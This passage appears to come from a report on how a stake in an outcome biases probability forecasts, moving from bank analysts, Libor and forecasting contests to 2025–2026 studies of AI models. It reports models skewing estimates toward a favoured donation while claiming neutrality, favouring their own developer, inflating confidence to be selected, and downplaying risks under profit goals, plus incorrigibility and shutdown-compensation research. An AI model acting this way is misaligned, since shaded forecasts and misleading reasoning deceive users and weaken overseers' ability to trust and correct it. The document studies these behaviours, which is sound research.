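Mayraz's result seems to contradict the dice experiment, where people who stood to gain from an event gave it a lower probability. One likely reason is that the odds of a dice roll can be calculated, which leaves less room for optimism than predicting a price does. Mayraz found less bias on charts that the students considered less uncertain. The participants in the dice experiment, in Burkina Faso, also had more reason to hedge, since the high bonus was more than a fifth of a graduate's monthly starting salary. An outside payoff can therefore move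 a report in either direction, depending on how much the forecaster knows and how much money is involved.

Mayraz ruled out lying by giving participants nothing to gain from it. Advisers who earn a commission can gain by lying, so Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues separated lying from self-deception by varying when advisers learned about the commission. Their participants recommended one of two investments to a client, and the commission depended on which one they recommended. Some learned about the commission before evaluating the investments, and others only after evaluating them privately. An adviser who was simply willing to lie could give the same bad advice in both cases.

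Advisers who knew about the commission from the start were more likely to give biased advice, and knowing early also changed their own view of the investments. Even a minimal justification for the better-paying investment sustained the bias, but it disappeared when the researchers removed every justification.

### Share analysts

Analysts at investment banks publish ratings such as "buy" and "sell" on companies' shares. The same banks earn large fees for bringing companies to the stock market, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst tells people to sell its shares. A favourable rating therefore brings the bank an audience gain, paid by the company rather than the investors who rely on the rating. The analyst also gains if winning business for the bank helps their pay or promotion.

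The finance researchers Roni Michaely and Kent Womack measured the effect in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). They took American companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991 and compared "buy" ratings from the bank that had sold the shares with those from other firms. Over the following year, the shares recommended by the selling bank did about 18 percentage points worse. The same banks did better when they recommended companies that other banks had brought to market, so the problem wasn't simply that they were bad at choosing shares.

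That comparison shows bias but doesn't establish dishonesty. A company may choose the bank that sincerely thinks most highly of it, and a bank that wins business this way will tend to be too optimistic about its clients. Analysts who spend months with a company's managers may also talk themselves into liking it.

In 2002 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged internet shares that the firm was rating favourably in public. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle conflict-of-interest charges, and to separate their analysts further from their bankers.

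### Libor

Libor was a set of benchmark interest rates used in loans and financial contracts worth trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks stated the rates at which they believed they could borrow from other banks. A bank's traders held contracts whose value depended on Libor, so the bank was helping to set a number it had bet on. The banks were estimating interest rates rather than probabilities, but the incentive problem is the same.

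For much of the 2000s, the US dollar Libor panel had 16 banks, and the rate was the average of their submissions after the four highest and four lowest were dropped. If a bank among the middle eight raised its submission by 0.01 percentage points and stayed among them, Libor would rise by an eighth of that, or 0.00125 percentage points. A trader due to receive three months' interest at Libor on $10 billion would receive an extra $31,250. Dropping the extremes limited what one bank could do, but a very small misstatement was still worth making and was almost impossible to see in the published figures.

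Regulators found the evidence in emails and chat messages. In June 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority reported that Barclays staff who submitted the dollar rates had received at least 173 requests from traders between 2005 and 2009. The traders asked for higher or lower rates depending on their positions, so a statistician looking for submissions that were consistently too high or too low could have missed the manipulation.

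During the financial crisis, Barclays managers also told submitters to keep their figures down, because a high submission suggested that other banks no longer trusted Barclays. This was an audience gain, and such distortions were probably much larger. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared banks' submissions with the cost of insuring against their default, and estimated that Citigroup's were too low by about 0.87 percentage points on average. The estimate is rough, because panic was also affecting the price of default insurance.

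### Contest prizes

Forecasting websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open rank their users by accuracy. Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of users on its public site. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that contests with prizes for the top few places reward people for distorting their probabilities.

A simple contest shows why. Suppose 100 people forecast five unrelated events, all believe each event has an 80% chance, and the highest total quadratic score wins the prize. If everyone honestly reports 80%, they all tie and each gets 1% of the prize. Now suppose one of them reports 100% for every event.

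| Events that happen | Probability | Score from reporting 80% | Score from reporting 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 4.8 | 5 |
| Four | 41% | 4.2 | 4 |
| Three or fewer | 26% | 3.6 or less | 3 or less |

The exaggerator's average score is lower, at 4.0 instead of 4.2, but they win the whole prize a third of the time. Others would soon copy them, and the prize would then go to whoever had taken the right gamble. A contest like this makes people seek risk, so it pushes reports towards 0% and 100%, which is the opposite of what risk aversion does.

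A ranking can reward dishonest forecasts even without a cash prize. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and similar sites was not proper, and that overstating a probability could improve a forecaster's expected score. They also quote a forecaster in the top 1% on another site, CSET-Foretell, who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company within about four years. A "yes" could earn points at any time, but a "no" would count only at the end of that period, when the forecaster expected to no longer care.

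Rankings by average score also discourage people from answering hard questions. Many sites use the Brier score, which is one minus the quadratic score, so lower is better, and a forecaster who honestly reports a probability *p* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*). Someone with an average score of 0.16 will make it worse, on average, by answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly.

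Competitors also have a reason to withhold what they know. One top-ten Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Nine of the ten leading users commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. These low rates are only suggestive, since people also skip comments because writing them takes effort. The argument about incentives is solid, but neither the comment rates nor the anecdotes measure how much prizes change the probabilities people submit.

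### Telling lying, self-deception and hedging apart

A forecaster who gains if an event happens might misstate its probability for any of three reasons.

| Reason | Effect on the report | Change that should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Raises it, if that makes the event more likely or pleases someone who rewards the forecaster | Keep the report from anyone whose response would benefit the forecaster |
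| Self-deception | Raises it, even if no one will act on it | Reveal the stake only after the forecaster has formed a view |
| Hedging | Lowers it | Pay out either the stake or the score for accuracy, chosen at random |

These effects can cancel out. Someone who hopes for an event and also hedges against its failure might report the true probability by accident, so an accurate average doesn't prove that the stake had no effect.

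An experiment could separate self-deception, hedging and lying by varying three things together. Researchers would tell one group about the stake early and another late, and would pay half of each group for only one task, chosen at random. The difference between the early and late groups would measure self-deception, and the difference between the two payment methods would measure hedging. To measure lying, the researchers would also vary whether anyone acts on the report. Mayraz, Gneezy et al. and Blanco et al. each used part of this design, but none used all of it.

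Investigators can't rerun a bank's history to see what a forecaster would have said if he had learned of his stake only afterwards. They need a record of what he thought at the time, so private messages mattered a great deal in the Merrill Lynch and Barclays cases. Investigators can use such messages to catch people who wrote that they knew their report was false. They can't use them to catch an analyst who had come to believe in a client's shares, because his emails would agree with the published rating.

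## Tests of AI systems that report probabilities

Researchers can ask an AI system the same question many times and change only what it stands to gain, which they can't do with a bank's history. Several teams ran similar tests in 2025 and 2026. Most recorded what the models stated or chose, and only a few recorded probabilities.

### Where an AI's stake could come from

The most obvious source of an audience gain is the reward used in training. If raters' approval earned part of that reward, the model may have learned to please its readers. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives the same upward shift as the *k*/(2*a*) formula for the chatbot and the founder when the reward rises steadily with stated confidence.

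A company that deploys a model can also give it a goal in its instructions, such as maximizing profit. In training, the model learned to pursue the goals in its instructions, though it never received any of that profit.

Models may favour the company that built them. The company could have trained them to, or they could have picked up the bias from their training text without anyone intending it. Researchers have to infer this kind of stake from the models' answers because they can't assign it.

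An AI agent that trades on prediction markets has the simplest kind of outside payoff, because it holds contracts that pay out if an event happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI forecasting firms that also trade. There, the firm holds the position, and its model has a stake only if the firm takes trading results into account when training or instructing it.

### A stake or a mistake?

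A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. AI models are often miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to any stake in the outcome. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes KalshiBench, which tested leading models on prediction-market questions that resolved after their training data ended. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made calibration worse.

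Models also overestimate their own chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict, before taking any action, whether they would complete command-line tasks. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

The evidence points more towards this overconfidence being honest error than salesmanship, although an agent that sounds capable does get more work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates. If a model had exaggerated only in its reports, its decisions should have been more cautious than its stated numbers implied. However, a model that exaggerated in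 both its reports and its decisions would look the same as one making an honest error. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) considered whether the overconfidence comes from models preferring their own work, and concluded that it doesn't.

Calibration scores are a poor way to detect a stake because they usually ignore the direction of the errors. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests for direction by asking each model for both the chance that a plan succeeds and the chance that it fails. Answers of 65% and 45% add up to 10 points too many, and a pattern of such answers shows whether the model leans towards good news. Alignment training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, reduced the tilt in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models. So training can create a tilt, but a general tilt towards good news isn't a stake in any particular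 event. The test would also miss a model that estimated a 60% chance of success but reported 75% for success and 25% for failure, because those answers add up to 100%.

What distinguishes a stake is that the report changes when the stake does, while the question and the evidence stay the same.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the summer 2026 round of a Metaculus tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, though four of the professionals finished above every individual bot. The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

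ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, mixes questions from prediction markets with questions that software generates from databases. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading AI systems and superforecasters were roughly equal. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with people who forecast two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in this question, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result doesn't have this problem, because the people and the bots forecast in the same season.

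Most of the leading systems are specialized. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

None of this shows that the forecasts are free of shading. A system that shades an honest forecast by three percentage points, as some bookmakers do, worsens its average quadratic score by only 0.0009, so its leaderboard position is almost no evidence of whether it has a stake that shifts its forecasts by this much. Comparing forecasts with results is a more direct test, but it needs a lot of data. For events near 50%, it would take about 1,100 independent results for a three-point tilt to stand two standard errors from zero, even if the system leaned the same way on every question.

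### Training on forecast scores

Developers can now train a model directly on a proper scoring rule. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter model questions about real events and rewarded it with minus the squared error of its probability. One version of the reward gave a missing or garbled answer −1, the worst possible score. A softer version gave it −0.25, the score a 50% forecast always gets, so a model with any useful information still did better by answering.

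Training a model on a proper score seems to improve its forecasts. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the same reward to live questions as they resolve, and reports that accuracy and calibration improved over successive days of training. The survey also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalize whatever happened.

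Better calibration doesn't necessarily mean that a system is much better at predicting which attempts will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent to state its chance of success. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the exact reward, against a true success rate of 5.7%. Much of the improvement came from learning that it usually fails. Its ability to tell successes from failures early in a task improved more modestly. The chance that it gave a randomly chosen success more confidence than a randomly chosen failure rose by 5 to 10 percentage points.

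A model that forecasts its own success also influences the event, because it chooses the answer as well as the confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how Damani and colleagues dealt with this. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, the expected reward is *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

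With a logarithmic penalty, a model can score higher by giving an answer it knows is wrong. If its answer has a 50% chance of being right and it reports that honestly, its expected score is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 (using natural logarithms). If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0%, it scores 0. Both penalties are proper, but under the logarithmic one the model does better here by making its own failure certain and predicting it perfectly. This is a small example of the preference for predictable worlds that Oesterheld and colleagues described.

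### Agents that gain by sounding confident

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to assigning a stake and measuring its effect on a probability. Six AI agents each contributed to a task, such as answering a web query, and stated the probability that their contribution was relevant. A coordinator then selected the two agents that reported the highest probabilities. Two of the six agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the other four on small Qwen3 models.

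The researchers held each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked for its confidence again under different stated payoffs. The control was a request with no stated payoff.

| Stated payoff | Rise in confidence over the neutral request | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff for selection |
|---|---|---|
| A benefit for being selected | 21.8 points | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a quadratic score | 7.0 points | 51.6% |

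The score helped but didn't solve the problem, because an agent gets the whole benefit of selection as soon as its report reaches the cutoff, as with the sale at a 50% threshold in the earlier example. If selection is worth 0.05 and the weight on the score is 1, an agent gains by exaggerating when its estimate is up to 22 points below the cutoff.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With both the selection benefit and the score, reports differed from the agents' initial beliefs by an average of 32.5 points, and 75.3% of agents crossed the cutoff. When the researchers deducted the selection benefit from the agents' pay, the average gap fell to 0.7 points. The two experiments measured distortion differently, but together they suggest that the limited distortion in the first was partly due to poor arithmetic.

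It's unclear how far this result applies to ordinary use. The researchers told the agents how the payoffs worked, and a model may have treated getting selected as its task. The agents were also forecasting the value of their own contributions. They gained from a high report whether or not the contribution turned out to be relevant, so the experiment tests an audience gain rather than an outside payoff.

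### Estimates with a donation attached

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether models skew their estimates without being told to maximize a payoff. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an odd quantity, such as the total number of spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend that will send a donation to a good cause if the estimate is above a set threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In a reversed version, a low estimate sends the money to the good cause.

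The threshold was the model's median answer when nobody mentioned a bet, so if the bet had no effect, half of the model's answers would fall on the good side. Across nine such questions, about 90% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on that side, compared with 58% from GPT-5.6.

The bias persisted when the researchers named UNICEF instead of a generic good cause. But it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

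The models' written reasoning shows how the estimates moved. In one example, any answer below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. Most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate did not favor the good cause.

Such reasoning is the closest equivalent to the private emails at Merrill Lynch, and as evidence it has the same weakness. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good donation. Claude models usually wrote that their estimates were honest, but the overall distribution of their answers shows that many weren't. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to detect their own bias, or that training may have penalized them for admitting it. Adding "Don't give a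 biased answer" to the request reduced the bias in two older Claude Opus models but had little effect on Opus 4.7.

The experiment is very well controlled because its two versions differ only in which side of the threshold triggers the donation. But the models estimated quantities, not probabilities, and the donation depended on the estimate itself rather than on how many spots giraffes really have.

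### The model's own developer

Another test in *Value Leakage* did measure probabilities. A user says they are thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks for the chance that the "AI bubble" will pop within five years. A lower probability is better news for the investment. The researchers used six company names and three wordings, and collected 21,000 answers from each model.

| Model | Change in the probability when the user names the model's own developer instead of another company |
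|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | No bias found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 points |

The Claude models' shifts are similar in size to the bookmakers' shading, or somewhat larger. No reader could spot one in a single answer.

Naming a company might have changed the question slightly. Some answers, particularly Gemini's, discussed the named company's prospects, which a reader could consider reasonable. A second test made that interpretation less likely. The user quoted a post that criticized language models and tagged an AI company, then asked for the chance that *any* company would reach human-level general AI through language models by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Gemini gave one about 3.9 points lower when the post tagged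 Google.

Betley and colleagues infer a model's stake from these answers, so they can't tell whether the GPT models had no preference for OpenAI or had one and kept it out of their answers. They also developed most of their tests on Claude models, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair to Claude.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, studied wording rather than probabilities. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other AI models graded how favourable each response was. The analysis adjusted for some models being more favourable in general and some stories being worse. On a scale where 1 means total favouritism towards a model's own maker, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

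OpenAI's models favoured OpenAI in their wording, but the two that Betley and colleagues tested didn't favour it in their probabilities. The difference may come from the choice of models, since Finke and Casper included older ones and found that the newest were the least biased. It may also mean that a model can favour its developer in its wording without doing so in its probabilities. Either way, a test of wording doesn't reliably show whether a model's probabilities are biased.

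### Instructions to make a profit

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used prompts to give models a stake in the outcome. Eight models reviewed documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace incidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Some prompts included a paragraph saying that the model's primary objective was to maximize the company's profitability, which the control prompts omitted.

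Across 3,600 trials, the profit goal raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The effect varied widely by model, with shifts above 15 points for o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini and almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5.

A recommendation can reasonably depend on the goal, since a company that cares about costs may want fewer alarms. A rating of a risk's severity should depend on it much less, yet those ratings also fell when the models were told to maximize profit. In So's interpretation, this is motivated reasoning. But in a follow-up with four models, telling them to use "sound business judgment" had about the same effect as telling them to maximize profit, and so did giving them a goal of both profit and safety. Their answers stayed the same only when safety was the sole goal. The models may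 therefore have been imitating a typical manager, without treating profit as something they stood to gain. Asking for the probability of a serious accident within a year, with and without the profit goal, would have been a better test.

In a related case, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments in which a prompt gave the model a reason to recommend a sponsored product. A short added request from the user removed the effect in all twelve models, though this remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. The test measured recommendations, and it suggests that some of these biases are shallow.

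A model with no stake in the outcome can also pass on the bias of someone who has one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test called Fin-Bias, in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a company report, even a fake one. If an analyst's rating was biased because their bank wanted the company's business, the model's answer would carry that bias.

### Statements under pressure

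*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model in a situation that encourages it to lie, then asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. Comparing the answers distinguishes lying from ignorance, which an ordinary accuracy test can't do. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has more than 1,500 examples of six kinds, including invented statistics and requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods.

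In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, by then an old model, was honest in 53.6% of cases. Adjusting its internal activity raised that rate to as much as 81.2%.

MASK's neutral questions are a useful model for other tests because they elicit what a model believes, whereas bookmakers and bankers keep their beliefs private. But MASK often pressures a model by instructing it to present a false story, so a lie may show obedience more than self-interest. The benchmark also records whether a model affirms or denies a fact, so it would miss a forecaster who believes 60% but reports 65%.

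### Agents that forecast and trade

Trading agents look like the best place to find a bookmaker's problem in an AI system, but existing studies mostly measure whether the agents make money. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), an agent running on the small model GPT-4.1 nano traded heavily and lost money, while a simple rule based on past prices made a profit. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that agents' stated confidence didn't track their performance in Alpha Arena, another trading test.

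Profit depends on both the forecasts and the trading rules, so it is a poor measure of either. Losses like these therefore don't show that the forecasts were bad, let alone shaded. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the rules for choosing and sizing trades, and the results improved considerably.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents traded with one another on 50 questions. Each agent saw the current price and stated its confidence, and a fixed rule turned the gap between the two into a bet. An agent that already held a position therefore had a reason to overstate its confidence in that position. But prices and holdings both changed between rounds, so a changed forecast could reflect information from the new price rather than the agent's stake.

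*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet a fictional currency on their own answers. Betting did not significantly improve their accuracy, but the size of a bet helped indicate whether the answer was right, and answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time. These models gained only by being correct. None of the four trading studies gave an agent a position and then compared its forecast with one from an identical agent that had no position.

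### What a direct test would need

| Test | What the model could gain from | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | A high report | Probability |
| Betley and colleagues, donations | An estimate on one side of a threshold | Quantity |
| Betley and colleagues, AI bubble | Good news for its developer (inferred) | Probability |
| So | The company's profit | Judgements and recommendations |
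| *The MASK Benchmark* | Going along with the pressure | True or false statements |

None of these tests gives a model an outside payoff on an event and measures how the model's reported probability changes while the question and evidence stay fixed. In that case, theory predicts that a risk-neutral forecaster will not shade its report and that a risk-averse one will report a lower probability.

Researchers could cheaply test whether a stake in the outcome shifts the probabilities a model reports. They could choose a few hundred yes/no questions that a model is unlikely to have a stake in, such as whether a river will pass a certain level next month, and supply the same evidence every time. In one version the model's side gains if the event happens, in another it gains the same amount if the event doesn't happen, and in a third it has no stake. Half the difference between the average reports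 in the first two versions would measure the shift towards the favoured outcome, and researchers could calculate it without waiting for the outcomes. If repeated answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 400 answers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between versions on that question.

Researchers could vary when the model learns of its stake and whether anyone will act on its report, as in the proposed experiment on human forecasters. They could also include some dice rolls, for which the model can calculate the right answer, to test whether any bias depends on uncertainty, as Mayraz found it did with wheat prices.

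The main weakness of prompt-based tests is that a prompt can only describe a stake, and a model may treat the description as fiction. In a more expensive version, researchers would create the stake by training several copies of one model on the same questions, rewarding one copy for its forecasting score alone and the others for the score plus a payoff when certain events happen. As in the merger example, training should reward a copy for shading its probabilities only if its reports can affect those events. Comparing the copies on new questions would show whether the shading spreads to events they can't affect.

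## Safeguards that remove the stake

The most direct way to stop a stake from distorting a forecast is to remove the stake. Betting businesses do this in several ways, most of which resemble proposals for AI oracles.

| What betting businesses do | Counterpart for an AI oracle | What someone has to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay off bets with another firm | Compensate the system so that it does equally well either way | The size of the stake | The other firm's margin, or the compensation |
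| Match customers with one another and charge a fee | Train a predictor that has no goals | Which goals the training produced | Biases in the customers or the data remain |
| None | Score only the answers that nobody reads | How events turn out when nobody reads the answer | Most answers teach the system nothing |
| Ban players, officials and staff from betting | Stop whoever runs the oracle from holding a position | Who has a stake | The price loses what insiders know |

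The third row has no betting counterpart because nobody can bet at odds they can't see.

### Offsetting the stake

In an earlier example, a bookmaker took £80 on a football match having more than 2.5 goals and £20 on the opposite result, all at odds of 1.90. It stood to lose £52 if "over" won and make £62 if it lost. If it now lays off the risk by betting £60 on "over" with another firm at the same odds, it makes £2 whatever happens. Without that bet it would have made £5 on average, so laying off costs it £3, which is the other firm's margin on £60. Large bookmakers seldom think this worth paying. Laying off also removes only the bookmaker's exposure to the result, so it could still profit by overcharging loyal fans.

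A forecaster's stake can be offset in the same way. The forecaster who believed 50% but reported 35.5% had logarithmic utility and a bonus of 1 if the event happened. If someone also pays it 1 when the event does not happen, it gets the same bonus either way and its best report returns to 50%, but whoever pays has to get the amount right.

| Payment if the event doesn't happen | Best report (belief 50%) |
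|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 59.1% |

A payment that is too large gives the forecaster a stake in the opposite result. Even the right payment doesn't remove ordinary risk aversion, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% would report 66.0%.

Sometimes only the forecaster can observe the stake. Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, develop two kinds of procedure for this case. One starts by inferring the stake from the forecaster's other choices. The other assumes that there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring.

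For AI systems, the closest proposal is a family of "indifference" methods. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates them with a robot at a concert. The robot gives out "18 and over" wristbands at the door, and later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a human spot check, which covers 1% of people, finds a mistake. The robot would maximize its total by giving everyone a wristband, which earns an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

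One remedy is for the designers to deduct points when the robot moves from the door to the bar. The deduction equals what the robot then expects to earn from serving drinks. Each customer with a wristband is worth one point at the bar, and the deduction cancels that point, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. The deduction has already been made by the time the robot reaches the bar, so the robot still does best by serving only people with wristbands.

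The same correction could work for the merger oracle. Suppose the system forecasts whether the regulator will approve the merger and then manages the firm's shares. Right after the forecast, the developers deduct the profit the system now expects. If forecasting 90% instead of 70% made approval more likely, the deduction would rise by as much as the expected profit.

This method doesn't require the developers to understand everything the system values, but they do need the system's own estimate of its future reward. If they based the deduction on their own estimate, the system would still have something to gain whenever the two estimates differed. They can't rely on asking the system for its estimate, because understating it would reduce the deduction, so they would have to read it from inside the system.

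Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that a system would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting the correction from its own reward, so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest deducting slightly less than the full amount, which would give the system a small incentive to keep the correction.

The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines an AI that receives compensation for letting people shut it down. In one version, the compensation equals the reward the AI would expect once it has reached the point where someone can press the shutdown button. Depending on the exact rewards and penalties, the AI may still gain by never reaching that point. Similarly, if developers compensated the merger oracle only for the regulator's decision, it could still have a stake in whether the regulator opened a review.

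### Paying in lottery tickets

Compensating forecasters for a stake doesn't correct for their risk aversion. *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2013) proves that no fixed schedule of payments can elicit a probability from forecasters regardless of their attitude to risk. The person paying sees only whether the event happened, not what the forecaster believes or how much the forecaster dislikes risk.

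Forecasters can be paid in chances of winning a prize. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives an example with a prize of $50. Under the quadratic score, someone who reports a 30% chance of drawing a red ball earns 51 points if the ball is red and 91 if it is white. Each point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. The forecaster ends up with either $50 or nothing, so the only way to do better is to raise the overall chance of winning. That chance is the expected score divided by 100, and it is highest when forecasters report the probability they believe.

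Harrison and colleagues tested this on 138 people, who watched a spinning cage of red and white balls and estimated the share that were red. The answers of people paid in money were on average 14.2 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 18.7 for those paid in lottery tickets. The lottery group was also more accurate, with an average error of 12.8 points compared with 15.2 for the money group. Both differences are what we would expect if lottery tickets reduced the tendency of risk-averse people to move their answers towards 50%. But each person gave only one answer, and Schlag and van der Weele cite earlier experiments in which lottery payments failed to make people behave as if they were risk-neutral.

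Paying a forecaster in lottery tickets doesn't remove an outside payoff. Suppose a forecaster with logarithmic utility has savings of 1, will gain another 1 if the event happens, and can win a prize of 1. The prize would raise its wealth from 2 to 3 if the event happens, and from 1 to 2 if it doesn't. The second increase is worth more to it, so if it believes the event has a 50% chance, it reports 36.9%. The distortion would disappear if the outside payoff also came as tickets for the same prize, but the forecaster's employer usually doesn't control that payoff.

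The economist Robin Hanson proposed letting people insure themselves before they forecast. They would play an insurance game before learning anything relevant to the event, and later receive their forecasting scores in lottery tickets. A simplified version with ordinary insurance and very small score payments shows how this could work. The homeowner on the river bank believes a flood has a 10% chance, but she would pay up to 25p for £1 paid out after a flood, because she would need the money then. If insurance costs 20p per £1 of cover, she buys it until another pound of cover is worth exactly 20p to her.

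She then sees the river rising, which is four times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't. Her reported odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, so she reports 50%, although her belief is only 31%. An observer who knows the price of insurance can work out that her new evidence multiplied the odds by four, without knowing her original belief or how much she needs the money. Knowing how strong her evidence was is often more useful than knowing her opinion.

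The scheme fails if she already knows about the river when she buys the insurance. This is a serious problem for an AI oracle, because its training data may already contain much of the relevant evidence.

### Operators that hold no position

In a pari-mutuel pool, common at racetracks, customers' losing stakes pay the winners. If customers bet £600 on one horse and £400 on another and the operator keeps 15%, the remaining £850 pays £1.42 per pound bet if the first horse wins, or £2.13 if the second does. The operator keeps £150 either way, so its book is always balanced.

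On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other at prices they choose. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a match between Germany and Italy on Betfair, the largest exchange. One customer bets £1 on Italy at odds of 4.3, and another puts up the £3.30 needed to pay the winnings. Betfair holds the money until the match ends and takes 2% of the winner's profit.

Even Betfair has a slight preference about the result. It earns 6.6p from this bet if Italy wins and 2p otherwise, so it makes more when outsiders win. But it doesn't set the odds, so it can't easily act on that preference.

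This arrangement produces very good forecasts before matches begin. Whelan compared the last price before kick-off with the results of 200,622 football matches and found no bias. The prices become much less accurate later in a match. In roughly the 87th minute, people who accepted offers on the least likely results lost about 70% of their money on average, and those who posted their own offers to bet on outsiders lost almost as much. A comeback with a price implying a 3% chance therefore had a chance of about 1%. Whelan suggests that people judge probabilities poorly when watching an exciting match with little time to think.

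Betfair has no stake in who wins, but its customers can still be mistaken, and a customer with a stake elsewhere can still move the price. The betting chains at Ascot could have forced down Fujiyama Crest's odds on an exchange too, by betting more than the people who thought the price was wrong were willing to bet against them.

### Predictors without goals

An AI system with no goals would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed such a system in 2025 under the name "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that work, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. The "disinterested" predictor that he and his colleagues described in 2026 is a later version.

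The argument for this design is that training can't reward the system for influencing outcomes. Suppose a developer trains a system on stored questions about past bank runs. If the system gives a 90% chance to a run that never happened, training adjusts it to give a lower number. It can't improve its score by causing a run, because the outcome is already recorded. If the developer instead published each forecast and trained the system on what happened next, the system could improve its score by making banks easier to predict.

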